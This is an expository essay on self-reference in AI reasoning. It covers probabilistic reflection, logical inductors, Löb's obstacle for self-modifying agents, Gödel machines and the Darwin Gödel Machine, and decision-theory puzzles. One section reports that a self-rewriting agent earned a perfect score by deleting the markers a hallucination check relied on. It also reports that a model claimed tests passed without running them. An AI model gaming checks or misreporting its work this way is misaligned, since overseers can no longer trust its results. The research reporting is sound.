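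In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), the post that introduced the result, Yudkowsky considers a version of the sentence with 30% in place of one half. He says such an agent thinks there is about a 30% chance that its probability for the sentence is infinitesimally below 0.3, and a 70% chance that it is infinitesimally above. An infinitesimal difference is smaller than any ordinary fraction. As with any coherent assignment, the agent's probabilities amount to a distribution over models, and in some of these models its probability for the sentence differs infinitesimally from 0.3.

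The reflection principle also works in reverse. If the agent gives any positive probability to the claim that P(φ) lies between a and b inclusive, then P(φ) does lie there. Otherwise P(φ) would lie in some open interval that doesn't overlap that range, and the agent would be certain that it did. So the agent is never wrong about its probabilities by more than an infinitesimal amount. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, one of the paper's contributors accepted the loss of exact statements as modest, and noted that programmers don't rely on exact comparisons between computed decimals either.

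The agent needs intermediate probabilities for this. If it could use only 0 and 1, assigning 0 to L would make it certain that L's probability was below one half, and therefore certain of L. Assigning 1 to L would make it certain that L was false.

### Why a suitable assignment exists

L is one of infinitely many sentences that refer to the agent's probabilities, and the principle has to hold for all of them at once. The proof that some coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies the principle resembles the search for prices in a logical inductor.

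Let Q be any coherent assignment that gives the original axioms probability 1. An assignment R describes Q if, for every true statement of the form "Q(φ) is between a and b", R gives probability 1 to the same statement with the agent's symbol P in place of Q. The goal is to find an assignment that describes itself.

Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply directly, because many different assignments can describe the same Q. A generalisation by Shizuo Kakutani covers this case. As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains, the coherent assignments form a space of the right shape for Kakutani's theorem, which then has three further conditions:

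- Some assignment describes each Q. The original axioms don't mention P, so one can take any model of them and let P stand for Q's values.
- Any mixture of two assignments that describe Q also describes Q. This holds because a mixture of two assignments that are both certain of a statement is certain of it too.
- The relationship survives limits. If R₁ describes Q₁, R₂ describes Q₂ and so on, and the two sequences approach R and Q, then R must describe Q.

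The last condition depends on the intervals being open. If Q(φ) is strictly between a and b, then from some point on, the values Q₁(φ), Q₂(φ), … are too. The assignments that describe those later values are certain of "a < P(φ) < b", and therefore so is R. If the intervals were closed, Q(φ) could equal an endpoint while every Qₙ(φ) was outside the interval, and R would not have to be certain that P(φ) was in it.

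### What the principle leaves out

The proof shows that an assignment exists without showing how to find it, and no program can compute one if the axioms include those of PA. With such a program, one could go through all sentences and adopt each sentence or its negation, whichever was more probable given those already adopted. If the two were nearly equal, either would do. This would mechanically produce a consistent theory that extended PA and proved or disproved every sentence, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out.

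According to the *Walkthrough*, the agent also can't give probability 1 to the general statement that it obeys the principle, because a contradiction would follow. A later post on the Alignment Forum, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, proves a stronger result. A coherent agent that obeys the principle must give probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and also obeys a version of the principle stated in its own language. It is therefore certain that it is incoherent, violates that version, or both. So it can know each of its probabilities almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about itself in general.

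The paper ends by claiming that Tarski's result is partly "an artifact of the infinite precision demanded by reasoning about complete certainty". This seems a fair explanation of why the paradox goes away, but P is not a substitute for truth. The agent assigns L a probability of exactly one half, so L is false, but the agent can never work this out.

### The computable version

A logical inductor is computable but becomes coherent only in the limit, so it needs more slack. It also needs a separate sentence for each day, so let Lₙ be the sentence "the price of Lₙ on day n is below 50 cents".

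Garrabrant and colleagues prove an introspection theorem about the market's beliefs about its own prices. Suppose an efficient program writes out sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and on day n we look at the price of the claim "today's price of φₙ is between a and b". Choose margins δₙ that shrink to zero, which an efficient program must also be able to write out. There are then errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that:

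- if the price of φₙ is inside the interval by more than δₙ, the claim costs more than 1 − εₙ
- if the price of φₙ is outside the interval by more than δₙ, the claim costs less than εₙ

For example, take the interval from 70 to 80 cents, on a late day when the margin is 1 cent. If φₙ costs 75 cents, the market assigns a probability near 1 to the claim that φₙ's price is in the interval. If φₙ costs 65 cents, it assigns that claim a probability near 0. If φₙ costs 70.3 cents, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the price is within 1 cent of an endpoint.

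If the market mispriced such claims too often, a trader could profit. When φₙ costs 75 cents and the claim about its price is cheap, the trader buys the claim and waits for the deductive process to prove it, which happens once that process has in effect rerun the market's program for that day. The margin is needed because traders' orders must vary continuously with prices, so they can't switch on or off abruptly at the edges of the interval.

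Like the inductor's other guarantees, this one doesn't cover any single sentence on a single day.

### How traders push L towards one half

If Lₙ costs 40 cents on day n, it is true, and a trader who buys a share will eventually collect $1, for a gain of 60 cents. If Lₙ costs 60 cents, it is false, and a trader who sells a share keeps the 60 cents. A trader could repeat this forever if the price kept returning to 40 or 60 cents, or if it stayed any fixed distance from 50 cents, so the day-n price of Lₙ has to approach 50 cents as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues call this result paradox resistance and prove it for any threshold strictly between 0 and $1. With a threshold of 80 cents instead of 50, the price would approach 80 cents.

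Even when the price is close to 50 cents, a trade pays well if the trader picks the right side. At 49.9999 cents, Lₙ is true and a share gains about 50 cents. But the trader would need to buy at 49.9999 cents and sell at 50.0001, and a continuous strategy must trade zero shares at some price in between. A steeper strategy can profit from smaller deviations, which forces the price closer to 50 cents, but some deviations are always too small for a given strategy to exploit.

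The price can't be 50 cents every day, because each Lₙ would then be false and a trader who sold one share at a time would gain 50 cents on each. This selling pushes the price slightly below 50 cents on some days, which makes Lₙ true on those days. If 60% of the sentences were true, buying at about 50 cents would gain an average of 10 cents a share. So the fraction of true sentences must keep returning to about one half, and no efficient method can pick out in advance a set of days on which the price is reliably too high or too low. The market prices claims about the last decimal places of its own price much as it prices claims about the remote digits of π. Later, anyone with enough time can rerun the program and check whether the price was below 50 cents.

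Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to someone whose friend has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how confident the person is that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, their confidence in this very claim will be below 80%. If they become sure of the claim, their confidence is too high for it to be true. If they start to doubt it, it starts to look true again. Their confidence ends up so close to 80% that they can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

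### Whether an agent needs graded beliefs about itself

Few agents will have to bet on L, but a forecaster can face a similar problem outside logic. Suppose an app publishes the chance of a traffic jam on a bridge, and drivers respond to the forecast. If the app publishes 0%, drivers flock to the bridge and the chance of a jam is 90%. As the forecast rises to 100%, the chance falls steadily to 10%. If the app could only announce "jam" or "no jam", it would be wrong nine times in ten whichever it chose. A forecast of 50% is exactly right, because jams then occur on half the days. If all the drivers instead switched routes at 50%, no forecast would be right, and the app would face the same problem as an agent betting on L. An accurate answer is possible for both the app and the market because the response to it is gradual.

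This is a good argument for graded forecasts when the forecast affects the result. It is less clear that an agent needs graded beliefs to avoid contradicting itself. Yes-or-no beliefs about B lead to a contradiction only if the agent always knows whether it believes something. PA is an example of what happens otherwise. If "believes" means "proves", B is the sentence "PA does not prove B". Assuming PA is consistent, it doesn't prove B and can't prove that it doesn't, so no contradiction arises.

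However, the limit on PA is severe, because there is no sentence that PA can prove to be unprovable in PA. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so proving that PA fails to prove even one sentence would amount to proving that PA is consistent, which Gödel showed PA can't do. By contrast, an agent that obeys the 2013 principle can know every one of its probabilities to a million decimal places. Graded belief therefore lets the agent stay consistent while giving up very little self-knowledge.

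An agent could also withhold judgment on L and similar sentences. Catrin Campbell-Moore developed a theory of this kind in *How to express self-referential probability* (2015), adapting Saul Kripke's account of truth, in which paradoxical sentences are neither true nor false. In her theory, the agent may be able to say only that the probability of such a sentence is somewhere from 0 to 1. She also restates principles about self-knowledge with a truth predicate. She replaces a statement about the agent's probabilities with the claim that the statement is true, so the principles needn't apply in the same way to statements that are neither true nor false.

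Withholding judgment does no harm when no decision depends on the sentence. But the traffic app has to publish something, and "between 0% and 100%" doesn't help drivers. MIRI's complaint about undefined sentences also partly applies here, since an agent would need some way to tell which questions about itself were worth more thought and which had no answer.

*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) keeps classical logic throughout and looks for basic axioms for probabilities that can apply to sentences about those same probabilities. It cautions against assuming that there is a single correct theory. That seems right, because the theories give up different things. The 2013 principle gives up exactness and computability, Campbell-Moore's theory gives up a definite probability for some sentences, and logical induction gives up guarantees on any particular day.

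Finally, an agent might never represent its own probabilities. AlphaZero uses its value estimates to choose moves without having any beliefs about those estimates, so L isn't a problem for it. An agent can even respond to its own uncertainty without such beliefs. For example, a program can ask a person for help whenever some internal number falls below 0.6 without needing a belief about what that number is.

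This doesn't work as well for an agent that has to plan around its own future judgments or tell someone how sure it is, as a language model does when it reports its confidence in an answer. Such an agent needs to know its own probabilities, but only roughly. If it knows them to the nearest ten percentage points, it can give L a probability of one half and correctly believe that this probability is between 45% and 55%. The paradox therefore gives no reason to require the near-perfect self-knowledge of the 2013 principle. It also places no limits on the agent's probabilities for sentences that aren't about the agent, such as "this digit is a 7". Those probabilities could be wildly miscalibrated even if the agent had accurate beliefs about what they were.

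## An agent that must judge a rewrite of its own code

Suppose an agent has written a new version of itself that should plan better, and it has to decide whether to switch. It can read both programs in full, but it doesn't have time to run the new one in every situation that might come up. The agent faces an empirical question about which situations will come up, and a logical question, which it hasn't worked out, about what the new version would do in each of them. A mistake could be permanent, because after the switch the new version makes all the decisions, including those about further rewrites.

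The agent can't judge a smarter version of itself by predicting each of its choices, because an agent that could do that would already be as smart as the new version. Similarly, someone who could predict every move a chess champion would make could play as well as the champion. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle in 2013, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. An amateur can still be confident that the champion will win, without knowing how. MIRI's researchers use the term Vingean reflection for this kind of reasoning, in which an agent judges a more capable one in general terms without simulating it. But the amateur's confidence comes from the champion's past games, and the agent has no such record for a program that nobody has run.

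In Soares and Fallenstein's military example, existing methods could verify that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but an artificial general running a whole war would be much harder to verify because it would come up with strategies that nobody had expected. The usual theory of rational choice tells an agent to work out what follows from each option and pick the best. This doesn't help an agent deciding whether to build a smarter successor, because it would have to work out what the successor would do. MIRI's researchers therefore studied agents that reason about their successors by formal proof. When MIRI announced a 2015 report on the subject, it explained that the researchers thought real agents were unlikely to act entirely on proofs but knew of no better formal model of abstract reasoning.

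### Rewriting only on proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had already designed an agent that works this way. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program with two parts, an ordinary problem solver, which may be mediocre, and a searcher for proofs. The program also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function, which measures how well the rest of its life goes after subtracting the cost of computing. The searcher generates candidate rewrites along with proofs about them. The machine carries out a rewrite only if it has proved that

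utility of switching to the rewrite now > utility of keeping the current program

If the machine keeps its current program, it goes on searching and may find a better rewrite later. The right-hand side of the inequality includes the value of that search, so a proof of the inequality also shows that waiting isn't worthwhile. Schmidhuber concludes that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal in this sense, if its axioms are consistent. The machine only has to prove which utility is larger, which it can do without calculating either. In his example, a rewrite doubles the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines, and he thinks it may be easy to prove that this is worth the brief time needed to install it.

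A Gödel machine can reason about uncertainty in its environment because its axioms include probability theory. It can prove, for instance, that a certain input has a more than 99.8% chance of occurring within the next 15,597 steps. But it assigns no probabilities to what a piece of code will do. However promising a rewrite looks, the machine won't make it without a proof that it is useful. The Gödel machine is therefore a model of a self-modifying agent that doesn't use probabilities for logical facts.

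The machine has to pass up every rewrite it can't prove useful in the time available, and Schmidhuber notes that in some environments it could never prove that any rewrite was useful. The search for proofs is also slow. The initial searcher tries out short programs that write proofs, and it gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If a program consists of 20 instructions chosen from a set of 50, it gets about one part in 10³⁴ (50²⁰) of the time. The total search time is a constant multiple of what the right program would need on its own, but here the constant is around 10³⁴. Schmidhuber expects the machine to speed up its searcher once it can, but it can't do that until the initial searcher has found a first proof.

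### Why a successor's proofs are hard to trust

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a difficulty that would remain even if proofs were easy to find. An agent might take an action only after proving in PA that the action is safe, under some exact definition of "safe". Suppose it is considering a successor that follows the same rule but has more time to look for proofs. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* uses the phrase "tiling itself" for an agent that builds successors of its own kind.

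The agent knows that its successor will take an action b only if PA proves "b is safe". To approve the successor, it needs to prove that any such action really is safe:

if PA proves "b is safe", then b is safe

The agent relies on this whenever it acts on a proof, so it seems like a formality. However, Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then PA already proves φ. (Löb's theorem also has a more welcome use, in helping programs cooperate.) One can derive it from Gödel's result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency:

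- Suppose PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", and form a larger theory by adding the axiom "not φ" to PA. The larger theory proves that φ is not provable in PA.
- If the larger theory contained a contradiction, PA would prove φ. So "φ is not provable in PA" amounts to the claim that the larger theory is consistent.
- The larger theory therefore proves its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent, which means that PA proves φ.

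Let b be an unsafe action. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, it doesn't prove "b is safe". By Löb's theorem, it then can't prove "if PA proves 'b is safe', then b is safe" either. So the agent can't use its rule to show that the successor will never prove that an unsafe action is safe. It can approve only those actions of the successor that it could have proved safe itself, but the purpose of building a successor was to avoid having to prove each action safe.

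Changing the axioms doesn't remove the problem. The philosopher Volker Halbach (2026) gives a short argument that no consistent system can prove all statements of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". Let γ be the sentence "γ is not provable", and suppose the system proves "if γ is provable, then γ". By the definition of γ, it also proves "if γ is provable, then not γ". Together these imply that γ is not provable, which is γ itself, so the system has proved γ. Almost any system that proves a sentence also proves that the sentence is provable, so the system proves that γ is provable, which is a contradiction. The argument assumes little else, so it applies to far more systems than PA.

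One partial solution is for the successor to use weaker axioms. An agent with an extra axiom that everything PA proves is true can trust a successor that reasons in PA. With a hundred such axioms, each one extending this trust to PA plus the earlier axioms, it can approve a chain of a hundred rewrites. But each successor has weaker axioms than the one before, and the last can't approve a successor with the same axioms as its own.

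An agent can also trust its successors too much. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a "procrastination paradox", in which an agent puts off an important task forever. Suppose the agent must press a button, but any day will do. Tomorrow's version will leave the button alone only if it has proved that a later version will press it. If today's version trusts that proof, it can conclude that the button will get pressed whatever tomorrow's version does, so it has no need to press it today. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button. According to *A simple model of the Löbstacle*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the strongest ways of adding trust lead to inconsistency, and weaker ones can lead to indefinite procrastination.

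The LessWrong post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the agent doesn't need to prove that its logic is sound, because it must already believe this to act on its own proofs, and the belief covers any proof in the same logic, whoever finds it. This describes well how mathematicians treat each other's proofs. But if the successor also acts on this unproved belief, the agent has to judge whether the logic and the belief are reliable together. If the agent adds the belief as an axiom, it gets a stronger system, to which Löb's theorem also applies. If it doesn't, it needs another account of how far to extend the belief and how sure to be.

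Schmidhuber's machine seems to face the same difficulty. His optimality result assumes that the axioms are consistent, which the machine can't prove. The difficulty affects even the faster subroutine, because a faster search makes later rewrites happen sooner. That is an improvement only if rewrites that come with proofs are good, which the machine can't prove in general.

### Trusting one's later beliefs

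Probabilities looked as if they might help. Giving up a little precision had let an agent describe its own probabilities without contradiction, and an agent that wants to use a successor's conclusions might also need only high confidence in them rather than certainty. But Soares and Fallenstein warned that many of the obstacles carried over to early probabilistic logics. This is to be expected where those logics still demand certainty, because the sentences a coherent agent is certain of form a theory. If the agent can always recognise these sentences and insists on being certain that they are true, it runs into Löb's theorem again.

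A logical inductor can come to trust PA without proving that PA is consistent. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's day-n price for "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches $1 as n grows. The inductor gains this trust much as Hardy came to trust Ramanujan, by seeing many claims hold up.

They also proved a self-trust theorem about the inductor's own later beliefs. Take an efficiently written sequence of sentences, and on day n consider the nth sentence, φ, together with a later day, such as day 10n. Let C be the claim that the price of φ on that later day will be above p. For large n, today's prices satisfy, up to an error that shrinks to zero,

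price of "φ and C" ≥ p × price of C

Dividing both sides by the price of C gives the usual reading of the theorem: given that it will later believe φ with a probability above p, the inductor now believes φ with a probability of about p or more. (As in the calibration theorem, the exact version counts later prices close to p only partially.)

To see why, suppose p is 90% and the market prices C at 30 cents but "φ and C" at only 15 cents, when it should be at least about 27. A trader buys one share of "φ and C" for 15 cents and sells 0.9 shares of C for 27 cents, leaving 12 cents. If C turns out false, neither claim pays, and the trader keeps the 12 cents. If C turns out true, the trader owes 90 cents on the shares of C, but φ now costs more than 90 cents, so the trader sells a share of φ to cover the debt. Because C is true, the share of "φ and C" pays whatever the trader owes on φ, and the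 trader again keeps the 12 cents. A market that kept making this mistake would lose unlimited money to a trader who repeated the trade, waiting each time for the claims to be settled.

The trader makes this profit without knowing whether φ is true, so self-trust doesn't guarantee accuracy. A reasoner could give 91% to every claim that a digit of π is a 7, know that it does so, and never change its mind. It would still satisfy the inequality, because its present belief of 91% is above the required 90%. Logical inductors avoid this mistake because they have other guarantees, such as learning frequencies.

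The theorem covers only part of what an agent needs to judge a rewrite. It applies only to beliefs, and an agent whose later beliefs are all trustworthy might still choose badly, for instance by leaving the button to a later version of itself that will also put off pressing it. It also applies only to later prices from the same market. If the successor is a program with a different design, the inductor has to learn how reliable that program is, for example by checking how often the claims it makes with 90% confidence come true, and a new program has no track record.

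The theorem also holds only in the limit, like the inductor's other guarantees, so it doesn't cover the particular day on which the agent has to decide. A guarantee of judging well eventually might be enough for an agent that can correct its mistakes, but one irreversible bad rewrite could leave the agent no chance to improve.

### Replacing proofs with tests

Engineers who build self-modifying systems now rely on tests. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced his proofs with scores on programming benchmarks. They considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are improvements. For example, a tool for running tests should help a coding agent, but if it was designed for one setting, it may confuse the agent in another.

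Each of their agents is a language model plus the code around it, which determines the agent's tools and how it goes about a task. The agents rewrite this code, but the model never changes. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one that could only view or overwrite entire files. In each round, the system does the following:

- It picks a parent from an archive of past agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring, though every agent in the archive keeps some chance.
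- The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark, proposes an improvement, and edits a copy of its own code to make it.
- The system tests the new agent, and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

An agent doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive. The best agent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, had two ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. A Gödel machine would have to reject such changes unless it could prove that they would lead to better results later.

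Each run lasted 80 rounds, and the one on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The other benchmark, Polyglot, covers several programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, did all the rewriting. The agents' discoveries included editing files by replacing specific passages, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with other models, and on a benchmark the agents had not evolved on.

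| Test | First agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used during the run | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, after switching the model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, after switching the model to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, using the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
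| SWE-bench, using the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last four rows are good evidence that the agents learned more than tricks that work only on one model or benchmark. The rewrites also seem to have made the agents better at rewriting. In a comparison run where the first agent did all the editing, progress soon slowed. A run without an archive, which always built on the latest agent, also did worse, because one poor rewrite made later improvements harder.

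The two Polyglot scores show a weakness of testing. The best agent solved 38.0% of the tasks the system used to select it, but only 30.7% of the full set. On 50 tasks, chance can easily raise or lower a score by 6 or 7 points, so the highest scorer among many agents will tend to be one that was lucky.

### A perfect score for removing the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also used the system to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes made up a tool call and its results when its input got very long. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its records whenever it really used a tool. If the model's own text contained those markers, the model was imitating tool use. They scored each agent on three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

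Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 with honest methods, such as deleting imaginary tool use from the output. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after two rewrites in its lineage. It had removed the markers that the check looked for, despite instructions not to change them, so the model could still invent tool use without the check detecting it. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, and they found that such cheating was more common when the agents could see those functions.

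Requiring a proof instead of a test might not have prevented this failure. A Gödel machine with this score as its utility function could have correctly proved that removing the markers would raise its utility. The fault was in the choice of measure, and better reasoning about what the code would do could have led the machine to the same trick sooner. Such reasoning would have helped someone who wanted to know whether the rewrite stopped the invented tool use, though in this case reading the change to the code was enough.

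### Whether testing is enough

Someone who has tested an agent on 200 tasks still has to predict what it will do on the next one. Even if they have its code and all its model's parameters, they haven't computed the result, which is a logical fact once the task and the program's random choices are fixed. On this view, testing can't replace reasoning under logical uncertainty, because drawing any conclusion from a test is itself reasoning of that kind.

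That is correct, but the reasoning is often easy. If an agent solves half of 200 randomly chosen tasks, it will probably solve between 43% and 57% of other tasks of the same kind. Introductory statistics is enough to calculate this range, without a theory of probabilities for sentences of arithmetic.

The calculation is much less useful when failures must be extremely rare. Passing n independent trials without a failure rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. Suppose an agent will rewrite itself 1,000 times, and people will accept a 1% chance that at least one rewrite goes badly wrong. Each rewrite may carry a risk of about 1 in 100,000, and showing this by trials alone would take around 300,000 failure-free trials per rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein point out that people often use formal methods when they need very high reliability, as with autopilot software.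 They suggest that an agent might do something similar for its most dangerous rewrites and use looser reasoning for the rest.

Statistics also depends on future tasks resembling the tests. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. The circuit passed its test, but presumably it would have stopped working in a room without computers. The missing knowledge was partly empirical, since it concerned what else was in the room. If a successor were smarter than its tester, the tester would be more ignorant of both the empirical and the logical facts.

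Logical induction doesn't currently overcome these limits on testing. An inductor also relies on track records to learn which programs to trust, and it has no guarantee for the first case of a new kind. A better theory would have to support conclusions about a successor with a different design, on a specific day, in situations unlike those it has already met.

For now, engineers can avoid part of the problem by not letting the agent judge its own successors. Zhang and colleagues kept the archive and the rules for choosing parents out of the agents' reach. The same outside program tested every generation, so no agent had to trust its offspring's judgment about further rewrites, and a bad rewrite did no lasting damage as long as older versions stayed in the archive. That program guided the search with measured success rates, which are rough estimates of how well an agent would do on other tasks,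 so the agents needed no such estimates themselves. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Seeking Collaborators* similarly proposed studying powerful AI under the assumption that some top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed, which might make it easier to argue that the AI will have desirable properties.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a later system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. It therefore tries to estimate what a rewrite will lead to as well as how it performs now. Two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). If a system could rewrite the procedure that judges its modifications as well, today's tests would show how well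 the new version performs, but it would be much harder to test which successors that version would approve.

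## Agents that predict their own and each other's choices

An agent that judges a rewrite of its code has to predict what another program will choose. It can also try to predict its own choice. If the agent is deterministic, its code and situation determine what it will do, so an agent that knows both could in principle work out its choice in advance. Until it finishes working this out, its choice is a logical fact it hasn't computed, and the agent might reasonably assign that fact a probability. The agent's beliefs can affect what it chooses, just as they can affect whether L, the sentence about its own probability, is true.

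### Taking five dollars instead of ten

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant give a short program that takes the $5. The program has its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whichever bill the program takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars

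where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, because the $10 bill really is worth more. But if the search is long enough, the program always takes the $5.

To see why, let S be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

- Suppose S has a proof that the search can reach. The program then takes the $5.
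- In that case S is true. Its first half holds because the program takes the $5 and gets $5. Its second half holds because the program doesn't take the $10, and a logician's "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false.
- The program's axioms are strong enough to prove all this, so they prove "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, they also prove S.

So the program finds a proof of S and takes the $5. The proof contains no error, though Demski and Garrabrant call it spurious. S is true, and so is the program's prediction that it will take the $5. More thinking wouldn't help, because the program has no false belief to correct.

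The program could instead search for short proofs first and act on the first full comparison it finds. It then takes the $10, because it is very easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But if the world's code does the same thing in a more complicated way, the spurious proof can be shorter.

Probabilities don't remove the difficulty either. An agent might compare the payoffs it expects given each action, which means calculating

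P(I get $10 | I take the $10) = P(I take the $10 and get $10) / P(I take the $10)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, this is 0/0. A logically omniscient agent that knows its own code is always certain of its choice. A bounded agent can keep some doubt about what it will do, but it may expect to act differently only if something has gone wrong. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and that therefore associates turning right with being insane. Similarly, suppose a hardware fault makes the agent take the $10 once in a million choices and also does $1,000 of damage. The average result when the agent takes the $10 is then −$990. This figure is accurate, but an agent that relies on it will keep taking the $5.

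People rarely have this trouble. Someone who knows they will take the $10 might think they would only take the $5 if they were blind, which is odd but harmless. A chess program avoids the problem by treating its move as an input. It computes what follows from each move without first predicting whether it will make that move. This works as long as nothing else depends on a prediction of what the program will do.

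### Trying each action now and then

An agent can get real evidence about actions it usually avoids by taking each of them with some small probability ε, which is called epsilon-exploration. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the ordinary ones. They suggest a rule that makes the agent take a different action if it is too sure which one it will take.

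In 2020 Garrabrant described a series of algorithms that use a logical inductor to predict their own output, which is either "left" or "right". The last three repeatedly play a game in which left always wins and right wins half the time.

| Algorithm | What it predicts | What it does | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrarian | Whether it will go left | Goes left if the probability is below 50%, otherwise right | The prediction approaches 50% |
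| Biased contrarian | Whether it will go left | Goes left if the probability is below p, otherwise right | The prediction approaches p |
| Optimiser | Its chance of winning, given each direction | Goes in the direction with the higher chance | It may go right forever |
| Exploring optimiser | Its direction, and its chance of winning given each | Takes any direction with a probability below ε, otherwise the one with the higher chance | It goes left with probability 1 − ε |
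| Imitator of its own wins | Its direction, and what its direction was if it won | Explores in the same way, otherwise copies the second prediction | It goes left with probability 1 − ε |

The contrarian has the same structure as the sentence L, with "goes left" in place of "is true", and its choices are just as hard to predict. So an algorithm can use self-prediction instead of a coin flip to make its choices unpredictable.

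The optimiser shows that an agent can predict its own actions accurately and still choose badly. Suppose that late in the game it always goes right. The inductor prices "it goes left" at 0.1 cents and "it goes left and wins" at 0.001 cents. Both claims are false, so both prices are almost perfect. But dividing the second price by the first gives a 1% chance of winning on the left, compared with 50% on the right, so the optimiser goes right again. It wins half its games when it could win all of them. The logical induction criterion doesn't rule this out, so whether it happens depends on the particular inductor.

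Exploration fixes this. With ε at 1%, the algorithm goes right about once in 100 rounds and wins about 99.5% of all rounds. Garrabrant explained that this stops working if ε shrinks to zero at any quickly computable rate. For example, suppose ε is 1/n in round n. In rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, the expected number of explorations is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or about 0.11. The algorithm may never explore in those rounds, so traders can keep the prices wrong there at very little risk. An agent can explore less and less often overall, but it has to keep exploring within every quickly computable selection of rounds.

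The imitator seems as if it should improve more gradually. If it goes left with probability q, it wins with probability q + (1 − q)/2, so the probability that it went left, given that it won, is

q / (q + (1 − q)/2) = 2q / (1 + q)

From q = 1/2 this gives 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. However, the algorithm needs a prediction that already matches what it will do, rather than one it reaches step by step. That requires 2q/(1 + q) to equal q, which happens only when q is 0 or 1. Exploration rules out staying at 0 and keeps q just below 1, so the imitator ends up where the exploring optimiser does.

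An agent can still learn the wrong lesson from exploring. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. If the agent steals something on a rare exploratory round, the interviewer may not foresee it, or may not think a single anomaly worth punishing. The agent learns that stealing is beneficial. But if it makes stealing its usual policy, the interviewer will see this in the code and won't hire it. The agent's evidence about unpredictable theft was correct, but it didn't apply to theft the interviewer could predict.

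Exploration also requires the agent to sometimes take an action it believes is bad. This does little harm in Garrabrant's game, but it would be reckless if the action were an irreversible rewrite. Another proposal gives each trader a possible action as input and has it predict what would follow if the agent took that action. The traders are scored only on the action the agent takes, and the proposal's inventors thought it would probably have the same problem.

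### A picture of the world that includes the agent

The security guard can't treat its action as a simple input, because someone else is predicting it. The same difficulty arises when two similar agents meet. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect, even though each would do better if both cooperated.

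An ordinary Bayesian agent considers a list of possible environments, each of which specifies what the agent would see after each action. The embedded agent in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead considers a list of possible universes, each of which contains the agent and gives probabilities for what the agent will do and see. After every step, the agent gives more weight to the universes that assigned high probability to what it did and saw.

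As a result, the agent's choice can be evidence about other agents. Suppose it considers two universes equally likely. In one, both players cooperate 90% of the time, and in the other, both cooperate 10% of the time. If the agent cooperates, the first universe becomes 90% likely, so the chance that the other player cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If the agent defects, the chance is 18%. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 1.64 points and defecting 1.36, so the agent cooperates. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. Under its main rival, causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice causes, so it would defect.

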